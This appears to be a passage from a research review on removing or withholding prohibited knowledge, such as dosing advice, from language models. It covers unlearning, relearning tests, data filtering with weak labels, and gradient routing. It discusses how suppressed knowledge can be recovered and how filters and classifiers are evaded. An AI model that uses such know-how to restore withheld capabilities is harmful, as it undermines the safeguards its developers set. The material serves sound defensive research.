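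2. If so, the system finds the closest matching answer in the forget set, and a language model picks out the phrases that would give it away.
3. While the model writes, the system keeps several possible continuations. It throws out any that ends in a forbidden phrase, or whose last word is too close in meaning to one.

The classifiers needed many labelled prompts. To block questions about 1% of the invented authors in a standard test set, Deng and colleagues used 880 prohibited prompts and 86,449 permitted ones. Many were variations written by a language model, such as rewordings and attempted tricks. For a Harry Potter novel, they used about 350,000 sentences of each kind. The classifiers missed at most 4.3% of reworded or disguised prohibited prompts and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of questions from general benchmarks. They may miss more prohibited prompts from real users, because the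 tests used the same kinds of disguise as the training data.

Before GUARD was applied, the model's answers about the invented authors overlapped with the prohibited answers by 98.5%. GUARD cut this to 39.1%, close to the 40.8% of a model that had never trained on those authors. Answers about the other authors didn't change. On news articles, GUARD suppressed too much. The model scored 4.9 on questions about the forbidden articles, while a model that had never read them scored 33.1.

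Both systems try to imitate a model that never learned the material. Liu and colleagues point out that a fixed refusal would deal with the danger, but that a model that never learned the material would be very unlikely to give one. For our company, imitation is the wrong goal, because if GUARD blocks "two tablets", the model may output "three tablets" instead. A classifier followed by a plain refusal would be much safer. GUARD also has to store the prohibited answers to block them, which would be awkward if a person had asked the company to delete their data.

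### How many examples, and which ones?

The company may need far fewer texts than the pharmacist has marked. Ren and colleagues report that on current benchmarks, using a random 5% of the forget set (the examples to be unlearned) produced about as much unlearning as using all of it. For the company, 5% would be a few hundred leaflets at most.

*ZeroUnlearn* edits a list of facts together, with one calculation for each layer that it changes. Lin and colleagues measured what happened as the list grew. Inside a chosen layer, a matrix W turns a vector k, which represents the subject of a fact, into an output m that helps produce the answer. The method replaces W with a new matrix that sends the k of every listed fact to a neutral output, such as the one that makes the model stop writing. It also makes the new outputs perpendicular to the old ones, so that no trace of m remains in them. The retain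 set is about 100,000 samples of general knowledge.

Right angles use up dimensions. If the layer's output has d dimensions, forgetting n unrelated facts leaves d − n for everything else. This loss is trivial for ten facts but noticeable for a thousand. The table shows the results on two sets of facts, MCF and ZsRE. "Old answer" is the average probability of the answer the model should forget. "Related facts" is the accuracy on neighbouring facts it should keep, which Lin and colleagues call specificity.

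| Facts forgotten | MCF: old answer | MCF: related facts | ZsRE: old answer | ZsRE: related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 20.6% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 20.6% | 24.8% | 28.5% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.9% | 27.9% | 27.7% |
| 200 | 0.9% | 13.3% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 12.2% | 20.7% | 20.5% |

On MCF, making the model forget 10 facts did not visibly reduce its accuracy on related facts, but making it forget 1,000 reduced that accuracy by about 40%. Most of that drop had already happened by 50 facts, though results for small sets varied a lot between runs. The model also forgot the target facts less well when there were 1,000 of them.

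On ZsRE, the old answers became less likely as the list grew, but performance on related facts also fell. Compared with the untouched model, forgetting 1,000 facts lowered the score for old answers by 13 points and the score for related facts by 9, which looks more like general damage than precise forgetting. Lin and colleagues recommend the method only for short lists and offer a second version for long ones. With 1,000 MCF facts, this version reduced the score for old answers to zero, but accuracy on related facts was still only 12.4%.

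How often a fact appeared in the training data also affects how thoroughly it can be removed. Krishnan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as others. They then used gradient ascent until the models answered fewer than 20% of questions about either group. The models could still complete the frequent biographies better than the rare ones, by about 20 percentage points.

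The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital occurred close together in that data, and compared common pairs with pairs at least 100 times rarer. The common pairs were harder to unlearn. Even when the model stopped giving a common answer, it still scored at least 99% when tested on whether that answer was true. The company should therefore expect the dose of a household painkiller to be harder to remove than that of a rare cancer drug, and should test the two separately.

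### Turning a request into a forget set

All of these experiments started with a finished list of things to forget. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied how to make the list. They imagined a provider that has to stop its model from reciting certain songs and books. The provider has the lyrics, but it doesn't know which training documents the model learned them from. Parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" turned up in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. The team found copies of lyrics even in a Python file and a restaurant review. One recent song matched a corpus from before its release because it quotes a poem from 1910.

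Jha and colleagues picked 50 works for each model to forget. They built some forget sets by keyword search through a training corpus. They built others directly from the test passages, which would normally be cheating, to see what happens when finding the text is not a problem. After unlearning, they counted how many passages each model could still continue word for word. The unlearning methods were RMU; SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no copy of the original model; and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the unwanted words made less likely. The figures are average reductions across three models.

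| Method | Search: requested works | Search: other works | Test passages: requested works | Test passages: other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | 100% | 84.9% |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | 100% | 84.1% |
| RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | 67.5% | 66.1% |

The effect of the same forget set ranged from almost none to nearly complete, depending on the method. A provider that tried only SimNPO might have blamed its search for the poor result. Results also varied between models. When given the exact test passages, RMU reduced recitation by 98.8% in one 8-billion-parameter model and by 24.5% in another.

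Every combination that stopped the models from reciting the requested works also stopped them from reciting most of the other songs and books. Jha and colleagues suspect that different works share much of their supporting text. Another possibility is that the models learned to stop reciting in general.

This may not bother a provider concerned only with copyright, since a model that recites fewer lyrics is still useful. With the search-based sets in the table, accuracy on factual questions about the works fell by less than 3 percentage points. Across six tests of general ability, UNDIAL lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points and RMU by 12.7. It would matter more in the company's case, because an assistant that stopped quoting numbers from leaflets altogether would also stop giving storage temperatures and expiry dates.

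### Is the knowledge gone?

The main objection to all the methods that change weights is that they mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Ren and colleagues found no theory or direct evidence showing that gradient ascent removes what a model learned from the forget set. The 5% result also casts doubt on removal, because the model is unlikely to be losing facts one by one if a small sample of the forget set works as well as all of it.

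Other experiments in their review suggest that unlearned models instead detect forbidden material and respond to it by answering badly. When researchers put a forbidden question next to a permitted one in the same prompt, the models failed at both. The models' internal states also support this explanation. Permitted material and material the models had never seen produced similar states, but the supposedly forgotten material formed a separate cluster. If a model had really lost that material, it should have processed it like anything else it had never seen.

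That makes one piece of evidence in *ZeroUnlearn* less convincing. Lin and colleagues show that their edit moves the model's internal states for forgotten facts into a separate cluster, and they take this as confirmation that the information is gone. A model that had only learned to recognise those facts could produce a similar cluster. Rewording the questions also brought some of the answers back. After the model had been edited to forget 50 MCF facts, the old answers had an average probability of 0.4% with the original wording and 4.6% with new wording.

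Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a stricter test in 2024, which Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. In the company's case it would work like this:

1. Unlearn the doses of 200 drugs.
2. Retrain the model on the correct doses of 100 of them.
3. Ask for the doses of the other 100.

The retraining gets the model to try to answer again. If it then gets the other 100 doses right, they were in the weights all along, because knowing one drug's dose is little help in guessing another's. The test depends on the facts being independent. If nearly every answer were "one or two tablets", the model could learn to guess the other doses.

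Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on random wrong answers. They used four sets of facts: the years of historical events, the birthdays of invented people, exam questions split by subject, and WMDP questions with overlapping facts removed. None of the methods came close to halving the models' accuracy on the held-out facts, even at settings strong enough to start damaging the models. Roger concludes that current unlearning is much closer to refusal training than to removing information.

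A reader of Roger's post objected that the test might be too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter were removed from a model, the gap left behind might match the missing knowledge so closely that a little retraining would recover the rest. The reply was that an attacker could probably exploit that gap too. The test can also be too lenient. Roger worries that a model could pass while retaining all the prohibited knowledge, if that knowledge were locked behind a password and ordinary retraining failed to bring it out.

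Later work has mostly supported Deeb and Roger. In a 2025 review, Ren and colleagues considered their test alongside a study in which a little fine-tuning on related but harmless data restored supposedly unlearned knowledge, and concluded that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Krishnan and colleagues found that the problem was worse in larger models, which were better at withholding answers to the forbidden questions but kept more of the underlying biographies. In Rathi and Radford's 2026 relearning test, RMU's restriction was easier to reverse than any of their data filters.

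Some attacks, however, make the problem look worse than it is. One kind adjusts a prompt's embeddings until the model produces the forbidden answer, but Ren and colleagues report that it can also make a model produce facts it never learned. In that case the attack itself supplied the knowledge, so its success is not evidence of what was in the weights. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this mistake because its retraining data excludes the facts being tested.

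### When suppression is enough

Retraining a model requires access to its weights, and most users only have a chat window. Liu and colleagues built their method for this situation, assuming that users can send prompts and read the replies, and perhaps the probabilities behind them, but have no other access to the model. The provider therefore only needs the outputs to be right. Ren and colleagues agree that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, and that a provider can reasonably prefer it if it meets the need.

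It would be a mistake to treat this as permission to stop testing.

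## How can a provider find prohibited material in unlabelled data?

Most of the company's data is unlabelled. The pharmacist read 5,000 texts, but the company has ten million web pages and old support chats. At a minute each, one person would need about 80 working years to read them, so the company has to use a small set of labels to sort the rest. The International AI Safety Report lists the main difficulties as high cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality.

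### Learning from marked and unmarked documents

Sometimes a provider has labels for only some of the prohibited documents and none for harmless ones. Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 10,000 that give dosing advice, and staff have marked 2,000 of these as they came across them. Statisticians call this positive and unlabelled data. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives a medical example, in which researchers compare diagnosed patients with a control group that includes some people who have the disease but don't know it.

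The company could train a classifier to separate the 2,000 marked documents from all the others. But the others include 8,000 documents with dosing advice, which the training treats as harmless. Since four out of five dosing documents have the wrong label, even an unmistakable dosing table scores only about 0.2, and the classifier would flag nothing at the usual threshold of 0.5.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that a single division can correct the scores. Let x be a document, with y = 1 if it is prohibited and s = 1 if it has a mark. Only prohibited documents have marks, so

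P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

The left side is what the classifier estimates. If every prohibited document had the same chance c of receiving a mark, the last factor is just c, and

P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c

In this corpus c is 2,000/10,000, or 0.2, so a support chat with a score of 0.15 has a 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 probability of being prohibited. The company needs this division to set a sensible threshold, but can skip it if it only wants a list of the most suspicious documents, because dividing doesn't change their order.

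If the company also knows that the chat has no mark, the probability falls slightly, to 0.71, because staff would already have marked some of the prohibited chats like it. Elkan and Noto's second method puts each unmarked document into the training data twice, weighted by this probability. This chat would appear once as prohibited with a weight of 0.71 and once as harmless with a weight of 0.29.

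In practice the company doesn't know that there are 10,000 prohibited documents, so it has to estimate c. Elkan and Noto do this by holding back some marked documents and averaging their scores, since a document that is certainly prohibited should score exactly c. In a simulation where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.193 from just 20 held-back examples. If many prohibited documents closely resemble harmless ones, the estimate will be too low and the corrected probabilities too high.

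Dividing the number of marked documents by c gives the total number of prohibited ones, here 2,000/0.2 = 10,000. But this works only if the marked documents came from the corpus. If the pharmacist's leaflets came from somewhere else, the company can't work out how common dosing advice is in the corpus from the two collections alone.

Elkan and Noto tested both methods on the real task of finding records that belonged in a specialised protein database. They had 2,453 records from that database and 4,906 from a general one, 348 of which also belonged. A classifier trained with every label correct was right 96.0% of the time. The weighting method reached 95.7% and simple division 95.0%. However, their task was much easier than the company's. In their data, 88% of the relevant records were already marked, compared with 20% in the invented corpus, and over a third of all records were relevant,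 compared with 1%.

### When people mark only the obvious cases

The correction assumes that the marked documents are a random sample of the prohibited ones. People often label the examples that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive, as Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. A pharmacist looking for dosing advice will find leaflets quickly, but may not notice a forum post that reads "I just take double when it's bad, never had a problem".

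Suppose the 10,000 prohibited documents are half leaflets and half forum posts, and that no harmless document looks like either. The pharmacist has marked 1,900 leaflets but only 100 posts. The marked share of all prohibited documents is still 0.2, but averaging the scores of the marked documents now gives 0.36, because 95% of them are leaflets.

| | Leaflets | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited documents | 5,000 | 5,000 |
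| Marked documents | 1,900 | 100 |
| Classifier's score | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Score divided by the estimated share, 0.36 | 1.05 | 0.06 |

All of these forum posts are prohibited, but the corrected score gives each a probability of only 6%. Using the true overall share of 0.2 would raise this to 10%.

The company might not notice the problem, because its test data has the same bias. A filter that caught every leaflet and no forum posts would have a recall of 50%, but the company would measure 95% on the marked documents it held back. It would also estimate that the corpus contained about 5,500 prohibited documents instead of 10,000.

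Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, proposed a weaker assumption, under which the marks only have to be random among documents that share certain attributes. If the attribute is the type of document, the company can divide the leaflets' scores by 0.38 and the posts' scores by 0.02 to get the right answer for both. Their algorithm alternates between guessing the missing labels and re-estimating how people chose what to mark, and it outperformed the best methods that rely on the stronger assumption. Bekker and colleagues also found that allowing for biased labels improved classifiers even when the researchers didn't know how the bias arose.

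These methods still need some information about the bias. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing approaches must either estimate each example's chance of receiving a label or make overly restrictive assumptions. If the pharmacist had marked no forum posts, those posts would score zero, and dividing that score would still give zero. The company would need the pharmacist to read some documents chosen at random, even though about 99 in every 100 would be harmless.

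### Labelling tokens with a model's internal features

Filtering individual tokens requires a label for each one, and labelling millions of words by hand is impractical. Rathi and Radford instead derived their labels from another language model's internal activations, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

People usually can't interpret the list of numbers that a model produces for each token, because each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of features from a large dictionary. Its training allows only a few features to be active for any token, so many features correspond to something a person can recognise. One feature in Rathi and Radford's autoencoder responded to "references to health and medical information", and another to research on a particular drug.

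They used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, and proceeded in four steps:

1. One language model wrote a short explanation of what each feature responded to. Rathi and Radford discarded explanations that did a poor job of predicting the feature's behaviour.
2. A stronger language model read the explanations and picked out the medical ones, using a written definition of medicine. This left 600 features.
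3. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average.
4. They then marked any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

They required two features in the third step because a single feature was often misleading. A general health feature, for example, might be active on a passage of biochemistry, which they wanted to keep. The fourth step extends the marks from keywords to phrases. In "insert the catheter", "catheter" might qualify by itself, then "the" as its neighbour, and then "insert" as the neighbour of "the". A keyword filter would have left most of the instruction in place.

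Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and the labels still contained mistakes. The method also depends on the dictionary having suitable features. A company that wanted to restrict only dosing advice might find many features for medicine but none that distinguished doses from diagnoses. Rathi and Radford expect similar gaps in more difficult subjects.

### Training a small classifier for the whole corpus

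Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled only a sample of 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. They then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from the sample, half of them medical.

The classifier has to read the words on both sides of a token. "Virus" could appear in a sentence about influenza or computer security, and the words that clarify its meaning may come after it. Rathi and Radford trained two small language models, one that read from left to right and one from right to left. For each token, they joined the two models' internal representations and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict whether the token was medical.

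They measured the result with the F1 score. With precision P and recall R, it is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The invented filter with 50% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.64, lower than the ordinary average of 0.70. Rathi and Radford's final classifier, which uses two models of 224 million parameters each, scored 0.894 on web pages it hadn't seen in training. An off-the-shelf model with 395 million parameters scored 0.812, while a pair with 61 million each, trained on educational web pages, scored 0.880. Training the small models on relevant text mattered more than using a bigger model. When Rathi and Radford filtered the same share of tokens with each classifier, the classifiers with higher F1 scores also produced better filters.

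An F1 of 0.894 measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, some of which are wrong. Rathi and Radford hoped the classifier would learn the general pattern and ignore errors that didn't fit it. They didn't want perfect agreement, because that would mean it had learned the errors too.

The score also depends on how common medical tokens are in the test. The classifier's accuracy of about 89% and its F1 together suggest that roughly half of the test tokens were medical. Suppose the company's classifier correctly labelled about 89% of both dosing and harmless tokens, but only one token in a hundred gave dosing advice. In every hundred tokens, it would wrongly flag about 11 harmless ones and correctly flag at most one dosing token, so its precision would be about 8%. A higher threshold would improve precision but reduce recall, so a provider looking for a rare topic would probably not match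 the published F1.

### How much do wrong labels matter?

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of bad labels in several ways. In one experiment they took their best classifier's output and randomly switched some labels from medical to harmless, or the reverse. If the classifier's accuracy is a and they switch a share r of its labels, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The last term accounts for wrong labels that become right when switched. With an accuracy of 0.89, switching 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters on corpora filtered with these labels. Extra errors did the most damage at first and less once the filter was already poor.

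A model can learn from even short passages that escape a filter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English training documents. But random switching only roughly imitates how filters fail. It leaves a few medical tokens almost everywhere, whereas a classifier trained without forum posts might miss nearly all the dosing advice in forums.

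Rathi and Radford found that a lower threshold for removing text can make up for a weak classifier if the model is large enough. The stricter filter removes nearly all the medical text and a lot of harmless text, but a larger model can learn more from the harmless text that remains. However, stricter filters also lowered performance on everything else.

Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier at two thresholds to delete medical documents from the corpus and to choose some of the deleted documents for training the model against medical knowledge. They set a low threshold for deletion because any medical document they missed would stay in the corpus and add to the model's medical knowledge throughout pretraining. The threshold for the second group was high because a harmless document there would train the model against knowledge it should have.

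The table shows what their reported rates would mean for a corpus with 10,000 medical documents. The precision in the first row is calculated from the F1 score and recall.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Medical documents missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | about 72% | 85% | 1,500 | about 3,300 |
| For deletion | 45% | 99% | 100 | 12,100 |
| For training against | 94% | 51% | 4,900 | about 330 |

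The threshold with the best F1 would have been a poor choice for either purpose, because F1 weights precision and recall equally and a provider rarely has reason to.

### Can a classifier improve on poor labels?

Token labels are hard to get, but a provider may already have labels for whole documents. Rathi and Radford tried giving each token the label of its document or sentence. With document labels, a harmless sentence about parking counts as medical if it appears in a hospital leaflet. Token classifiers trained on these labels were still effective filters, and only slightly worse than those trained on the autoencoder's labels. The difference grew somewhat with the size of the model trained on the filtered text. The company could therefore use the pharmacist's 5,000 document labels as a starting point for a token filter.

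In another experiment, Rathi and Radford tested weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. They trained a weak classifier, built on language models with 13 million parameters, on up to half of their labelled data. They then used it to label the other half and trained the 224-million-parameter classifier on those labels.

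The stronger classifier beat the one that had supplied its labels at the token level, but was consistently worse at the document level. One possible reason is that a collection of documents provides millions of token labels but only one label per document, so random mistakes in the token labels are more likely to cancel out. Whatever the cause, a provider with unreliable labels has a second reason to filter tokens rather than whole documents, besides keeping more harmless text.

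The experiment was easier than a real shortage of labels would be because the weak classifier, although small, had learned from labels that much larger models helped produce. A provider with no good labels would have a worse starting point.

### Language models as annotators

A large language model can also label documents directly from a written definition, so a provider with unlabelled data and a description can produce its own labelled examples. Glarou and Jaggi used a 30-billion-parameter model to label 50,000 randomly chosen web documents. Their instructions listed what counted as medical and what didn't, and told the model to judge each document by its subject instead of its vocabulary. The model had to choose between medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology and other, so that it could put nearly medical documents in a separate category. It answered five times for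 each document, and the majority answer became the label.

The annotator's F1 was 0.89 on 300 documents that Glarou and Jaggi had labelled by hand. If those were a random sample, only about 30 would have been medical, so a few different answers could have changed the score noticeably. The low-compute classifier they trained on the annotator's labels scored 0.78. That score measures agreement with the annotator, so it doesn't count mistakes the classifier copied from the annotator.

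The definition can also leave gaps. Glarou and Jaggi excluded psychiatry, pregnancy and public health from medicine, as did Rathi and Radford. Rathi and Radford based their definition mostly on the topics in the medical exams they used for testing, which was reasonable for an experiment. If the company used the same definition, an annotator could follow it perfectly and still leave in a page on antidepressant doses.

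Chen and colleagues found that their large prompted model did best on test documents but made the filter worse when they added it. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that some definitions of harm are too subtle to put into a prompt and that a model may learn them better from labelled examples. They also tried a method that needs only examples of harmful text. They trained one copy of a model on such text and flagged any document that this copy predicted much better than the original did. This method scored lower on their test documents than either the prompted model or the small fine-tuned one.

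A stronger model can check a smaller classifier's work and may find many false alarms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a safety classifier that scored a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, check 975 of the documents that scored 5. It agreed with that score for only 2.7% of them and rated 61% as benign. The false alarms included source code, spam and safety data sheets, which list the hazards of chemicals.

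This low precision did little harm in their case because they only added short comments to the flagged documents for the model to learn from, so a false alarm resulted in an unnecessary comment. Deleting the documents would have removed a lot of harmless text. They also note that the check covered only documents with a score of 3 or more, so it couldn't measure how many harmful documents had received a lower score.

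Running the small classifier over the whole pool took about 579 GPU-hours. The researchers estimated that a large model would need between 10,800 and 1.7 million GPU-hours, depending on the model, to write comments on 102 million documents, about a tenth of the pool. Writing comments takes more computing than answering yes or no, but the difference helps explain why providers use large models to label a sample and small ones to label the rest. It is hard to tell how well commercial developers do this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often omit how much data was filtered and how much computing it took.

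### Does the annotator need to know the topic?

In these experiments, the annotators were far more capable than the models being trained. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, helped label its data. Rathi and Radford warn that such a gap is harder to find when training larger models. A developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use as an annotator.

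How much an annotator needs to know depends on the topic. It can see that a leaflet gives a drug dose without knowing the correct dose, but it needs more knowledge to recognise that "half a blue one before bed" is also a dose, or that a routine-looking laboratory protocol solves a difficult step in making a weapon. People are also most likely to have missed these subtle documents, so the existing labels may not help much. To find them, the provider may need an annotator that already has the knowledge it wants to keep out of the new model.

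Even an expert annotator might miss some of the relevant text. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text *about* medicine, while the aim is to remove text that makes a model *better* at medicine. Some documents could do this without containing any medical knowledge, and the classifier would miss them. Rathi and Radford suggest estimating how much each piece of text contributes to the unwanted ability and filtering on that instead. They also suggest the option of leaving the text in and training the model to keep what it learns from that text separate, starting from a small number of labels.

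## Can training contain prohibited material that nobody labelled?

A model still learns from any dosing advice that the company's filter misses. Gradient routing is one way to deal with this. The company trains the model on everything, including the dosing advice, but steers what the model learns about dosing into a small set of parameters, which it then deletes. If the method works well, much of what the model learns from unlabelled dosing advice ends up in those parameters too.

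### Choosing where a model learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Ordinary training lets every text adjust every parameter. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update is

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η mⱼ(x) ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ

where mⱼ(x) is 1 if text x may change the parameter θⱼ and 0 if it may not. For a dosing leaflet, the company would set the mask to 0 for almost the whole model. The leaflet still passes through all of it, so the model can use its general knowledge of English to predict the next word. The mask only controls which parameters change afterwards.

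Cloud and colleagues applied this to language models in three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Before training, add extra neurons (the small units that make up much of each layer) to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen words in prohibited texts, reduce the step size for the original parameters in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
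3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on permitted text to repair the damage.

The team tested the procedure on a model with 28 million parameters, using simple children's stories. Stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the total, counted as prohibited. They then hid the labels on some of the prohibited stories and treated those stories as permitted.

Filtering was the hardest restriction to undo by retraining when every prohibited story was labelled, but routing did better when labels were missing, even after researchers retrained each model on 64 prohibited stories. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a post that argues for routing, reports that routing raised the loss on prohibited stories by about 0.5 when half of them were labelled, compared with about 0.3 for filtering. But routing also made the model worse at permitted stories,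 and the damage grew as more text was routed.

### Why might a few labels be enough?

Cloud and colleagues explain the result by absorption. Suppose the pharmacist's leaflets have trained a group of reserved neurons to predict doses. When the model later reads an unlabelled forum post about painkillers, those neurons activate and help predict it. The prediction is already fairly good, so the rest of the model has less to learn from the post.

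This might work because training corrects the model less when it already gives the correct next word a high probability. If that probability is p, the correction is proportional to 1 − p. Without the reserved neurons, the model might give "two" a probability of 0.05, for a correction of 0.95. If the neurons raise the probability to 0.8, the correction falls to 0.2, so the general parameters receive about a fifth of the correction they would have had. Filtering has no such effect, because deleting one leaflet doesn't reduce what the model learns from the next.

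In one experiment, the team routed only the word "California" to a single number in the internal state of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los".

A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "influenza" and "DNA". At first, deleting the reserved neurons hurt the model's performance more on ordinary web text than on WMDP's prohibited biology papers. The team then trained the model for 32 steps on web text and up to 20 steps on two of the prohibited papers. After that, its loss was 0.03 above the starting point on web text and 0.18 above it on the prohibited papers. The rise on the prohibited papers was still 0.17 when the team excluded the 20 routed words, so the effect had spread to other words. The effect was modest, since a rise of 0.18 means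 the model gave the correct next word about 17% less probability on average.

The failure of DEMix, an older design, also supports the absorption account. DEMix gives prohibited and permitted texts separate modules, and no text uses both. Cloud and colleagues found that deleting the prohibited module removed nothing unless every prohibited story had a label. The unlabelled stories had trained only the permitted module. Absorption requires the reserved neurons to be active while the model reads unlabelled text.

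### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published an improved version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserved 64 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. Attention heads carry information between words. The other parameters are general. The training rule depends on which of three groups a text belongs to.

| Text | Forward pass (predicting) | Backward pass (learning) | Parameters that change |
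|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled prohibited | Whole model active | Set the general parameters' gradients to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled permitted | Set the reserved parameters to zero | Ordinary | General only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model active | Ordinary | Both |

After training, the provider permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rule for permitted texts trains the model to work without these parameters, which limits the damage from removing them. The rule for unlabelled texts lets a stray dosing post change any parameter in the model, so for those texts the provider relies on absorption alone.

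The earlier method masks the signals that pass backwards between layers, whereas SGTM masks the parameters' own gradients. Blocking a signal also changes what earlier layers learn, which Shilov and colleagues found disruptive. The earlier method also let some layers that the provider never deleted learn from prohibited text. In a test on Wikipedia articles, a model trained with the earlier method finished at about the level that a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through.

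### How much gets through?

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove knowledge of Spanish, their prohibited topic, from a model with 64 million parameters. They trained the model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could hide the labels of an exact share of the Spanish ones.

Hiding even a few labels noticeably weakened filtering. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never read any. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, about as good as that model's was 80% of the way through training.

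To measure how much Spanish had reached the general parameters, the team trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. They then looked for the amount that made an ordinary model as good at Spanish as the SGTM model was after deletion. Leakage is the ratio

leakage = E / U

where U is the number of unlabelled prohibited tokens in the SGTM run and E is the number of prohibited tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, U was 144 million and E was 965,000, which gives a leakage of about 0.007. On average, about 150 unlabelled tokens taught the final model as much as one token would have taught an ordinary model. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

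Leakage in this model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Larger models leaked less at every rate of missing labels tested, but these models had only 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this trend continued at larger sizes, it would ease the worry that larger models can learn a dangerous ability from a few missed documents.

A small leakage can still matter in a large corpus. If the company left 50 million tokens of dosing advice unlabelled, a leakage of 0.007 would be equivalent to ordinary training on 350,000 of them, or 350 leaflets of 1,000 tokens each.

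The true figure may also be higher than 0.007. Deleting part of a model can make it give some words extremely low probabilities, which raises its loss even if it still has the underlying knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not when they measured leakage.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of absorption. Using a model trained with complete labels, they removed the masks and measured how strongly new stories in each language would change each group of parameters. Spanish stories changed the reserved parameters much more than English stories did, as expected if absorption occurs. But the general parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size, but they do not resolve the question.

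### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Spanish is an easy target because it differs from English in almost every word, whereas dosing advice shares much of its vocabulary with the rest of medicine. The team's second experiment was closer to the company's problem. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the prohibited topic. Their labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which classified 3.7% of the text as biology. They marked a random 10% of the other text as permitted and left the rest unlabelled.

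The real labels were already imperfect, so the team didn't hide any this time. An article filed under chemistry or medicine may contain plenty of biology. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which deleted only the biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

They reported the results as compute penalties. A 38% penalty means an ordinary model would need 38% less compute to predict that kind of text equally well. The aim is a high penalty for biology.

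| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology, with a penalty of about 5% on general knowledge. Filtering had a negative penalty because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on general text for more of them. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM's real penalty on general knowledge was closer to 14%.

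Our company would worry more about the middle column, since its assistant must still explain how medicines work. SGTM preserved much more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but much less than the weak filter. In exchange for that loss, it cut the remaining biology knowledge from the equivalent of 5% of an ordinary model's training to 1%. That reduction could be very valuable if the topic were weapons, but it doesn't seem to justify the loss for dosing advice. Shilov and colleagues defend the trade-off by comparing the models throughout training. At any given level of ability in the neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model.

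The team also tested relearning by training each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |

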